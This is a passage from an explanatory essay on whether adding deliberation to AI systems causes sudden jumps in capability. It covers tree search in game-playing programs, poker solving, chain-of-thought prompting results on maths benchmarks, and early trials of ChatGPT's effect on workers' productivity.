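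Ten years is also a high threshold in a field that moves quickly. If scores on a test have been rising by ten percentage points a year, a ten-year jump would need 100 points, the entire scale. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, did not meet the threshold, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. A model could therefore improve a lot in one step without producing a discontinuity in this sense.

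The historical cases give some reason to expect jumps in benchmark scores more often than in usefulness. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. A benchmark score is arguably more like a single feature than a measure of overall value. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

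AI Impacts suggests an economic reason for abrupt progress. If guns became a hundred times more valuable once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but buyers would pay for most of the benefit. The group presents this as theory and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The argument would apply to deliberation to the extent that better answers need expensive extra computation.

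An invention can also change the rate of later progress. Grace found a sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one of these changes coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new class of materials produced a jump in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. The printing press caused no clear jump in the number of books produced, but the time it took for production to double fell from 104 years to 43.

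### What should happen when deliberation arrives?

If deliberation was the last missing ability, adding it should cause a jump in models' scores on problems with many dependent steps and in their usefulness in deployment. If worse versions of deliberation come first, as Christiano's argument implies, both should improve without a jump, although improvement may speed up once developers see that the ability is worth investing in. The table adds the cases in which other abilities are still weak or people were already doing the deliberation themselves.

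| Situation when deliberation arrives | Scores on many-step problems | Deployed usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| It was the last missing piece | Jump in level | Jump in level |
| Other necessary abilities are still weak | Jump in level | Little change until they improve |
| People already used worse versions of it | No jump, perhaps a steeper slope | No jump, perhaps a steeper slope |
| Users had been doing the deliberating themselves | Jump in level | Modest gain, mostly in time saved |

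A jump in scores would count against Christiano's expectation for scores, but it would not show that deliberation was the last missing piece, because two other rows also include a jump in scores. Only a jump in usefulness would distinguish that case from the others. A steeper slope would take longer to recognise than a jump, because one good year after deliberation arrives could be part of either.

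## What did adding search to game-playing programs show?

Board games let researchers measure the value of deliberation directly, because they could run the same program with its lookahead switched on or off. The policy is the learned function that proposes a move from a position without looking ahead. Search tries out sequences of moves and replies before the program chooses a move.

*Learning to Play* recounts how Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, made Go programs much stronger by sampling promising lines of play instead of examining every one. Progress then stalled for years at the level of strong amateurs. No program beat a world champion until DeepMind combined the search with deep neural networks in AlphaGo, which defeated Lee Sedol in March 2016. Go programs had therefore lacked intuition, whereas critics would soon say that language models lacked deliberation.

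### Growing a tree of moves

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its single network, which takes in a board position and produces a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each possible move, and the value estimates the current player's chance of winning.

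Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations:

1. It starts at the current position and follows the highest-scoring move at each point until it reaches a position it has not examined yet.
2. It adds that position's legal moves to the tree.
3. It runs the network on the new position to get a probability for each of those moves and a value for the position.
4. It goes back along the line, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new value in each move's average.
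5. After many repetitions of these steps, it plays the move with the most visits.

During training, the program did 1,600 repetitions per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The score that guides it down the tree is

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average value found so far after the move, *P* is the policy's probability for it, *n* is the number of visits to it, *N* is the number of visits to all the moves from that position, and *c* is a constant that controls how much the program explores.

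Suppose there are only two legal moves, *c* is 1, and the policy gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3. After 100 visits, A has 80 visits with an average value of 0.50, and B has 20 with an average of 0.55. A scores 0.50 + 0.7 × 10/81, or about 0.59, and B scores 0.55 + 0.3 × 10/21, or about 0.69, so the next visit goes to B. If B continues to do well, it will overtake A in visits and the program will play it, although the policy alone would have chosen A.

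The search can therefore correct the network's first choice. The checker that Nye and colleagues attached to a language model did this too, but it could only accept or reject what the model proposed. Tree search can also explore a move that the policy rates as unlikely, and what it finds affects where it looks next.

### Turning search into intuition

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) compared the network to System 1 and the search to System 2. They worked on Hex, where two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Human players use intuition to decide which lines of play to study, and studying improves their intuition. The paper's training method, called expert iteration, uses the same loop.

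The network first plays games against itself to generate positions. A slow tree search then finds good moves in those positions, and the researchers train the network to imitate the search. The improved network guides the next round of search, which finds still better moves to imitate. Each round can gain only as much as the search improves on the network, and only if the network can learn to reproduce that improvement.

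Training the network on the share of the search's visits that each move received made it about 50 rating points stronger than training it only on the move the search chose, even though both versions predicted that move about equally well. Using visit shares penalizes the network only slightly for confusing two almost equally good moves, so training can focus on the decisions that matter.

After some training, the network played without any lookahead and won 87 of 162 games against the plain 10,000-simulation search it had learned from. Using the same network to guide a search showed that improving System 1 helped far more here than doubling System 2. The guided search beat the plain search in 97 percent of games, while a plain search with twice as many simulations beat the original in only 56 percent. Doubling the simulations was the relevant comparison because running the network halved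 the speed of the search.

The final program started with only the rules and won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. Later networks without search also outplayed earlier networks with search. AlphaGo Zero used an independently developed version of the same loop and about 100,000 times as much computation in training.

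### What was search worth?

Researchers usually measure playing strength in Elo ratings, which convert a difference in points into a probability of winning. If a player is *d* points ahead, then

*p*(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four, and one rated 400 points above wins about ten in eleven. Only differences between ratings in the same game are meaningful, so a rating of 2,500 in chess can't be compared with a rating of 2,500 in Go.

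AlphaGo Zero's network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, which also searched for five seconds per move, had a rating of 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network alone would almost never beat the full program, winning about one game in 200,000, though this figure is extrapolated from a tournament that included players of intermediate strength. Search raised the program from below the level of the best human player to more than 1,500 points above it, a margin reported in *Truth from Zero* (2017).

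Even without search, the network was only 89 points behind the original AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

The gain from search differs greatly between programs. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) rated two chess programs with and without search. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) did the same with several Hex networks.

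| Program | Gain from search, in Elo points | Chance of beating the same policy without search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 2,130 | Over 99.99% |
| AlphaZero, chess | 693 | 98% |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess | 566 | 96% |
| Hex on a 9×9 board, network early in training | 481 | 94% |
| The same Hex network, halfway through | 244 | 80% |
| The same Hex network, at the end | 171 | 73% |

The programs searched for different lengths of time, so the rows for different games are only roughly comparable. The three Hex rows come from one training run with the same amount of search, and the gain from search shrinks as the network improves. The network may have learned much of what search used to add. Programs may also play 9×9 Hex almost perfectly because the board is small, which would leave little room for improvement. Either or both explanations could be true. On a 13×13 board, a fully trained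 network still gained 269 points from search.

How well search plays also depends on the policy that guides it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) found that in 13×13 Hex, a learned policy with search beat the same policy without search in 81.1 to 99.6 percent of games. But the learned policy with search lost every game to search guided by a stronger, rule-based policy.

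Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. He trained about 200 Hex networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how much search they did when playing. On the largest board, a program with ten times as much training computation needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training. He suggested that search can substitute for training because it only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network across every position it might meet.

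Jones also looked for sudden spikes in performance, which might have meant that a network had learned something important, and found none. Strength rose smoothly with computation, and a program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the games. This fits Christiano's view that worse versions come first. It also shows that performance need not jump even when the difference between no search and full search is large, because a program can do any amount of search in between. Jones warned that the smoothness might be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

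### Poker and the coin

Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and later worked on reasoning at OpenAI, has used poker to argue that thinking time is valuable. Poker researchers typically computed a strategy, called a blueprint, in advance for a simplified version of the game, then followed it during play. Brown's lecture slides in *RL for LLMs* (2026) describe the annual contest between poker programs as having become a competition to scale up models. In 2015 his team's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes).

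Two years later the team's next program, Libratus, became the first to defeat top humans at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a key part of Libratus, a method for working out the current part of the game in finer detail during play. Brown later estimated, according to VentureBeat, that letting Libratus think for 20 seconds before a decision was equivalent to making the model 100,000 times larger. That ratio is much larger than Jones's, but Brown's compares thinking time with model size, while Jones's compares two amounts of computation. Neither ratio necessarily holds in other games, let alone in language.

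Poker is also harder to search than Go because players cannot see each other's cards. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the difficulty with a game in which only the first player sees how a coin landed. She can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents on average if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails. Or she can play, and the second player guesses how it landed. She loses a dollar if he is right and wins one if he is wrong.

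If he always guesses heads, she can sell on heads and play on tails, for an average gain of 75 cents. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time, which reduces her average gain to zero. If selling paid off on tails instead of heads, his best strategy would be to guess heads three-quarters of the time. His strategy depends on what she would have gained or lost by selling, so he can't find it by examining only the part of the game that follows her decision to play.

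Careless search can make a strategy worse. Suppose his blueprint is based on her playing more often with heads than with tails. If he searches on that assumption, he will guess heads every time, which she can exploit. In Brown and Sandholm's example, her best possible average gain rises from 50 cents against the blueprint to 75 cents against the searched strategy. They therefore developed search methods that are guaranteed to produce a strategy no more exploitable than the blueprint.

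### Grandmaster chess without looking ahead

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of this deliberation a network can do without. They had Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, rate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced over 15 billion ratings and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the ratings. The network rates each legal move, and the program plays the highest-rated one without considering any sequence of replies.

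The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero solved with search. It could hardly have memorised the answers, since only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this was lower than its rating against humans because humans often resign lost games that a program would play on, because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and because humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. In their own tournament, the network was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, which means it would win about one game in twelve.

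It also had trouble finishing games. When several moves appeared certain to win, it could switch between winning plans without completing any. The researchers had to use Stockfish to help choose among such moves, so even this program relied on some search.

A network can evidently absorb part of what search does into its intuition, but this one did so by learning from the results of searches that Stockfish had already run. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper from the Leela Chess Zero project, describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls the strongest chess engine, still relies on search.

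A single forward pass may therefore do more than the System 1 label suggests. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same, and found that deeper networks generally played better, up to about 16 layers. They thought successive layers might carry out some steps of a search, although the result does not prove this.

### What language lacks

Search is easier in games because the rules specify exactly what each move does, a computer can simulate millions of moves quickly, and every finished game has a clear result. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but its designers gave it all the rules, including those for scoring a finished game.

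Some language tasks come close to this. Others have almost none of it.

| Task | Exact rules for each step | Cheap simulator | Clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, chess or Hex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof in a formal language | Yes | Yes, a proof-checking program | Yes |
| Program with tests | Yes | Usually, by running it | Partly, because tests can miss faults |
| Maths problem in ordinary language | Only for some steps | Only for calculations | Yes, if somebody knows the answer |
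| Research report | No | No | No, readers may disagree |
| Negotiation by email | No | No | Sometimes, but only afterwards |

Verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check automatically, are the most like games. A coding program can try a change, run the tests and undo it. A program that emails a supplier can't try several versions and keep only the one that gets the best reply, because it can't take back an email once the supplier has read it.

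Tree search can be hard to use even on tasks whose answers can be verified. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, including passing, while a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands. Anthony, Nishihara and their colleagues point out that tree search relies on visiting the same positions repeatedly and averaging the results, which becomes impractical when there are too many possible continuations. It is also unclear how to value an unfinished argument. AlphaGo Zero learned to value unfinished games from millions of finished ones with known winners, but most arguments have no equivalent of a final score.

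Self-play does not carry over easily either. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space interview, Brown explained that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, programs that learn by playing themselves move towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That goal is sensible in chess, but mathematics has no opponent, and he expected the same kind of self-play to produce strange behaviour there.

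However, he did not think an automatic check was essential. He considered OpenAI's Deep Research very good at writing research reports, a task with no easy measure of success. He also did not think deliberation always helps. A model that does not know when someone was born can't work out the date by thinking for longer. He doubted that reasoning would have done much for GPT-2, just as a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without improving. This agrees with the Hex results, in which the policy limited how well search worked. It also suggests that deliberation can be the last missing ability only once a model's intuition is good enough for deliberation to help.

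Imbue (2023) quoted Brown in February 2023 as saying that researchers were putting great effort into larger models and more training, while the amount of computation a language model used to answer a question was "still fixed". He considered how to change this a big open question. In his 2026 slides, Brown asks whether there is a general way to scale the computation a language model uses when answering, and then turns to chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers published in 2022. With this method, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so it needs no game rules, simulator or search tree.

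## How does writing out steps help a language model?

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with a school arithmetic problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When a language model had to give the final number of apples straight away, it answered 27. When it wrote out its working first, it subtracted 20 from 23 to get 3, added 6 and answered 9.

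To answer without writing out steps, the model has to do both the subtraction and the addition in one forward pass. When it writes out the steps, one pass produces the 3, which becomes part of the text, so the pass that produces the 9 only has to add 3 and 6. The network is the same in both cases, but with written steps, a result from its last layer becomes input to its first layer in a later pass.

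Writing out steps lets a model do more computation before it answers. At two operations per parameter, a model with 540 billion parameters does about a trillion operations per token, so 40 tokens of working add about 40 trillion. The number of operations matters less than how many can run in sequence. If the network has 100 layers, a direct answer can depend on at most 100 layers of processing in sequence, while an answer that follows 40 tokens of working can depend on about 4,000. A longer question does not lengthen this sequence, because the model processes the extra words in parallel through the same 100 layers.

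### What one pass cannot do

Some long jobs are easy to split up. A hundred clerks can count votes at the same time and then add up their totals. It is harder to split up the job of working out where five cups end up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Clerks could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but a longer list would take more rounds. No known method finishes in a fixed number of rounds however long the list is. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it is limited in the same way as clerks who have to stop after a fixed number of rounds.

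*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines how transformers solve arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. Assuming a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept, the paper proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer these problems directly once they are long enough, unless its size grows faster than any power of the problem's length. But a transformer with only five layers can solve an arithmetic expression of any length if it writes out one operation at a time, and four layers are enough for the equations. The obstacle is therefore the number of steps that depend on earlier ones, and writing them out increases what Feng and colleagues call the network's effective depth in proportion to the length of the working.

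They also trained transformers on these two tasks and two others. Networks that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60 percent. Networks trained on enough worked solutions learned to solve the problems and also handled longer ones than those in their training data.

The number of steps a model needs to write out depends on the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) relates the number of written steps to the kinds of problem a transformer can solve. The table gives rough step counts for a problem 1,000 tokens long.

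| Written steps for a problem of length *n* | If *n* is 1,000 | What the steps make possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a fixed number of rounds can solve |
| About log *n* | 10 | Little or nothing more; no known practical example |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Following any list of instructions that updates a fixed set of states, such as the order of the cups |
| About *n*² | 1,000,000 | Finding out whether a route connects two points in a network |
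| Any fixed power of *n* | Varies | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of *n* |

These proofs use a simplified transformer and show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not produce them. The proofs also apply only to sufficiently long problems. The apple problem takes two operations, which should fit easily into the layers of a large network, so the limit can't explain why the model answered 27. More likely, the model had never learned to do both operations in one pass but had often seen each of them written down. Writing out steps can therefore help even when the network could, in principle, solve the problem in one pass.

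### Long addition on paper

Earlier in 2021, Maxwell Nye had attached a symbolic checker to a language model. Later that year he worked with a different group to test written steps. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed the models' trouble with long calculations partly to having to finish them in one forward pass. They kept the same architecture but changed the task so that the model could write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before it answered.

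To add 29 and 57, for example, the model writes that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and finally the answer, 86. The researchers trained models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. Even the largest model failed to learn the task without a scratchpad, but models above a certain size learned it with one. The larger these models were, the better they did on numbers with nine or ten digits, which they had not seen in training.

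A scratchpad also gives the model more to learn from, since every training example includes the working. To test whether this explained the improvement, Nye and colleagues took models trained with scratchpads and trained them further to answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never used a scratchpad, so the improvement evidently depended on having the working present when the model answered.

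On a second task, evaluating polynomials such as −7*x*² + 7*x* + 5, scratchpads raised the accuracy of a 137-billion-parameter model from 8.8 to 20.1 percent when it was given only four worked examples. They raised the accuracy of a smaller model trained on 10,000 polynomials from 31.8 to 50.7 percent.

The hardest task was predicting a computer program's output. Models could already write programs whose results they could not predict. In the scratchpad, the model recorded the value of every variable after each line. When trained on only 374 programming problems, it solved 5.1 percent of the test problems with the scratchpad and 10.3 percent when it answered directly. After the researchers added about 17,000 programs that the model itself had written, the scratchpad version solved 17.3 percent, while the direct version fell to 5.1 percent. With still more data, the scratchpad version solved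 26.6 percent. A model may gain nothing from writing out steps if it has not learned to record them correctly.

### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues got similar behaviour without any training. They wrote eight short problems with worked solutions and put them in the prompt before the question. The model continued in the same style, writing its own chain of thought before the final answer.

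Their main test was GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems in ordinary language that take several steps. PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9 percent when the examples in the prompt contained only answers and 56.9 percent when they contained the working. The previous best was 55 percent, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions. (GSM8K has since been saturated. The best models solve nearly all of it, so researchers can no longer use it to compare them.)

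Smaller models gained nothing:

| Model and approximate parameters | GSM8K, answering directly | GSM8K, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models wrote fluent reasoning steps that made no sense. In one problem, the model had to work out how many six-inch pieces someone can cut from four feet of wire. PaLM with 62 billion parameters multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest version converted four feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. Arithmetic errors were a minor cause of failure by comparison, since a calculator raised the largest PaLM's score only from 56.9 to 58.6 percent.

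A chain of steps can also fail at any step, so the chance of getting them all right is the product of the chances for each step. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 60 to 90 percent, its chance of getting five steps right rises from about 8 to 59 percent. In practice, errors are not independent and a model sometimes recovers from one, but the calculation suggests how steady improvement in single steps could make a useless chain useful. It is also consistent with Noam Brown's doubt that more thinking time would have helped GPT-2 much.

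Writing out steps helps little on problems that need only one step. On the easiest set in the same study, the largest PaLM scored 94.1 percent with or without written steps. On a set that required several operations, writing out the steps raised its score from 42.2 to 94.7 percent.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that writing out steps can help even without worked examples. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". Once the model had written its reasoning, they added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and ran the model again to get a result. With a 2022 version of GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on the problems with several operations, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. Eight worked examples were still better on GSM8K, at 48.7 percent. Gains depended on the kind of question,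 and accuracy fell slightly on one set of everyday commonsense questions.

Kojima and colleagues, borrowing the psychologists' labels, wrote that large models had been good at intuitive, single-step "system-1" tasks but had struggled with slow, multi-step "system-2" tasks, which step-by-step prompting now brought within reach. Adding a sentence to the prompt made up much of the shortfall on these problems without the new architecture that Bengio and Marcus had expected, but only in models that were already very large.

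### Is it the text or the extra time?

A chain of thought lets a model do more computation and gives it useful text to work from. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects using Google's LaMDA, which solved 6.5 percent of GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 14.3 percent with a chain of thought. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of words, it got extra forward passes but no intermediate results, and it scored 6.4 percent. To test whether the benefit came from reminding the model of relevant knowledge, they had it write its reasoning after the answer, and it scored 6.1 percent. Writing only an equation did not help on GSM8K either, although it did on simpler problems.

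Later experiments with dots had mixed results. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted full stops, spaces and other filler before a model had to answer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. Larger models gained much less, and too much filler lowered accuracy. The 12.4-point gain was the best result from many combinations of filler and length, so it probably overstates the gain to expect.

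A small benefit from filler is compatible with the theory. The model processes the dots in parallel, like the words of a longer question, so they allow more computation within a pass, but they do not carry a result from the end of one pass to the start of the next.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model whose chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as dots or a repeat of the question, can do no better than a computation of fixed depth. The researchers tested this prediction on lists of rearrangements of five objects, like the instructions for the cups. Small four-layer transformers that wrote down the arrangement after every instruction solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers erased this record just before the answer, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which is one in 60 because there are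 60 possible results. Networks trained to answer without a record could handle short lists, and the length at which they failed increased with the number of layers.

The same researchers erased the working of larger models, trained to write long chains, on competition maths problems. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. This evidence is weaker, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on such problems, and a model that has always trained with its working may do unusually badly without it. Shuffling the sentences of the finished working did no harm, because the answer is usually already in the text and the model only has to find it. The order of the sentences did matter while the model was writing them. Shuffling the individual tokens was as bad as erasing everything. The working could have these effects even if it were not an honest account of how the model reached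 its answer.

### Forty chains and a vote

A model can make a mistake early in its reasoning and never correct it. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so running the same prompt again can produce different reasoning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of generating 40 chains of reasoning for each problem and taking the most common final answer. This raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. A 20-billion-parameter model, whose chains were rarely right, improved only from 4.1 to 7.3 percent.

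Voting works because mistaken chains can end in many different answers. Suppose 40 percent of the chains for the apple problem end in the correct answer, 9, and the rest are spread over 27, 3, 29 and other numbers. The vote will usually pick 9, even though most chains are wrong. But if half of the chains ended in 27, the vote would almost certainly pick 27. Voting could therefore be a poor defence against a tempting wrong answer that many chains share, like the 10 cents of the bat-and-ball problem.

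Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains that the model assigned a higher probability. This made hardly any difference, because the model gave right and wrong chains similar probabilities. The vote needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits sums better than essays. It multiplies the computation by 40, but the chains do not build on one another, so voting makes the result of deliberation more reliable without making any single line of reasoning longer.

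In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) brought back the kind of search that game-playing programs use. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can subtract 9 from 13 to get 4, subtract that 4 from 10 to get 6, and multiply 6 by the original 4.

The method has the language model, in this case GPT-4, play several parts:

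1. It proposes possible first operations and lists the numbers that would remain after each.
2. It judges whether each set of remaining numbers can still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this three times to reduce the effect of chance.
3. The software keeps the five most promising candidates and discards the rest.
4. The model proposes next operations for those five, and the process repeats until one number is left.

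The researchers used 100 games that people had found relatively hard.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Vote among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| At least one success in 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate per round | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

Writing out a plain chain of steps did slightly worse than answering directly. About 60 percent of the chains had already failed after the first operation, only a few words in, because no combination of the remaining numbers could make 24, but the model continued anyway. Extra steps are of limited use if they all follow from a bad first one, whereas the search can abandon that line and try another.

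The Game of 24 suits tree search unusually well because, like a board game, it has exact rules and a clear result. The model's own judgments of partial solutions replace the learned value function that AlphaGo Zero used, and they only need to be roughly right.

### The bat and the ball again

Researchers disagree about whether a language model uses System 1 when it answers directly and System 2 when it writes out steps. Kojima and colleagues used "System 2" for the tasks that a chain of thought could solve. Yao and colleagues thought the choice of each token still resembled System 1, even in a chain of thought, and compared System 2 to searching among alternatives. *From System 1 to System 2*, a survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), put ordinary language models under System 1 and models trained to reason at length under System 2.

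Results from reflection tests, the best-known use of the System 1 and System 2 labels, are hard to explain with any of these accounts. In *Human-like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Large Language Models…*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's models problems like the bat-and-ball problem, along with trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer. As the models grew, they gave the intuitive wrong answer more often. This makes sense because a model has to follow the bat-and-ball problem fairly well to arrive at the intuitive answer of 10 cents, and one that produces numbers more or less at random will rarely give it.

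ChatGPT avoided most of these errors. It often wrote out its reasoning, as a person might on a notepad, which would fit the simple mapping. But it remained accurate when the researchers kept it from writing anything before its answer, so its immediate responses were also better than those of the older models. The results do not show why. Its training data may have included more problems of this type, or human feedback may have trained it to respond to them more cautiously.

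So a model can avoid a tempting answer without written steps, and writing them doesn't guarantee that it will. The title of a 2024 paper, *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast*, reflects the worry that models tend to follow one line of reasoning towards a conclusion they were already likely to reach. Wason's volunteers did something similar in his four-card task.

The bat-and-ball problem is hard mostly because it has a tempting wrong answer, which a well-trained network can apparently avoid in a single pass. Long lists of rearrangements have no tempting answer, but they are hard because they take many dependent steps. The accuracy of He and colleagues' networks on these lists disappeared when the written record was removed.

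Whether a problem takes too many steps for one pass also depends on the model. A network with more layers or more training can immediately answer a problem that another has to work out in writing. Similarly, Hex networks that learned from search came to play well without it. But the theory implies that for a network of any fixed depth, a long enough list of rearrangements will still take too many steps for one pass.

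## Did language models become more useful after chain-of-thought prompting?

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting roughly tripled the largest PaLM model's score on school maths problems. If deliberation had been the last ability that language models lacked, they should have become much more useful to people at around the same time, but only if much of people's work resembled a maths problem.

### Questions with an equals sign

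In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined which kinds of task models do better on when they write out steps. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with written steps and 56.1 without.

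"To CoT or not to CoT?" also reports tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, which showed the same pattern. Chain-of-thought prompting raised one model's score on the GSM8K math problems by 66.9 points, but it made little or no difference on common sense and reading comprehension. One of the commonsense questions asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and finding it requires no calculation.

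On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, as much as 95 percent of the improvement from chain-of-thought prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

There were some exceptions among datasets about knowledge, common sense and looser kinds of reasoning, where performance improved by more than chance would explain in 59 of the 182 pairings of a model with a dataset. But 26 of those 59 involved MMLU or a harder version of it, where the maths questions produced most of the gain. Several others involved murder mysteries or questions designed to need several steps.

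Sprague and colleagues also examined which part of problem-solving the written steps improve. They had models write a short Python program as a plan for each GSM8K problem, then compared ways of getting an answer from it. Answering immediately from the plan did not account for most of the gain from chain of thought. Working through the plan in writing did better, and running the program on a computer usually did better still. Much of what a chain of thought adds is therefore careful calculation, which ordinary software already does more reliably. A bookkeeper in 2022 already had a spreadsheet, so a model that could add up her invoices in writing would save her time mainly when nobody had set up the sum.

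These results come mostly from multiple-choice and short-answer questions, which are not what people usually type into a chatbot. Sprague and colleagues also tested one set of tasks with free-form answers, where planning the answer first helped only slightly. They did not test long plans with many actions, where written steps might matter more.

Chain-of-thought prompts soon became less useful. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports no significant gain from asking small models for a chain of thought, because recent ones often began with something like "Let's break this down into steps" anyway. A 2025 report by researchers at the Wharton School also describes the decreasing value of these prompts. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the possibility that such prompts now interfere with models trained to reason. Researchers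 were increasingly comparing a model that wrote out steps when asked with one that did so unasked, so these findings don't mean that written steps had stopped helping.

### What people used chatbots for

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran one of the first trials of ChatGPT, in January and February 2023. They gave 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks each, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Half of the participants could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second task. They took 11 minutes less than the others, who averaged 27 minutes. Experienced professionals graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and access to ChatGPT raised quality by 18 percent.

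A third of the participants with access to ChatGPT said they had submitted its first output unedited. Most of the others made superficial changes, and those who spent longer editing did not get better marks. Noy and Zhang point out that the tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, and did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped with an occasional analysis plan, but it probably would have added little to a press release.

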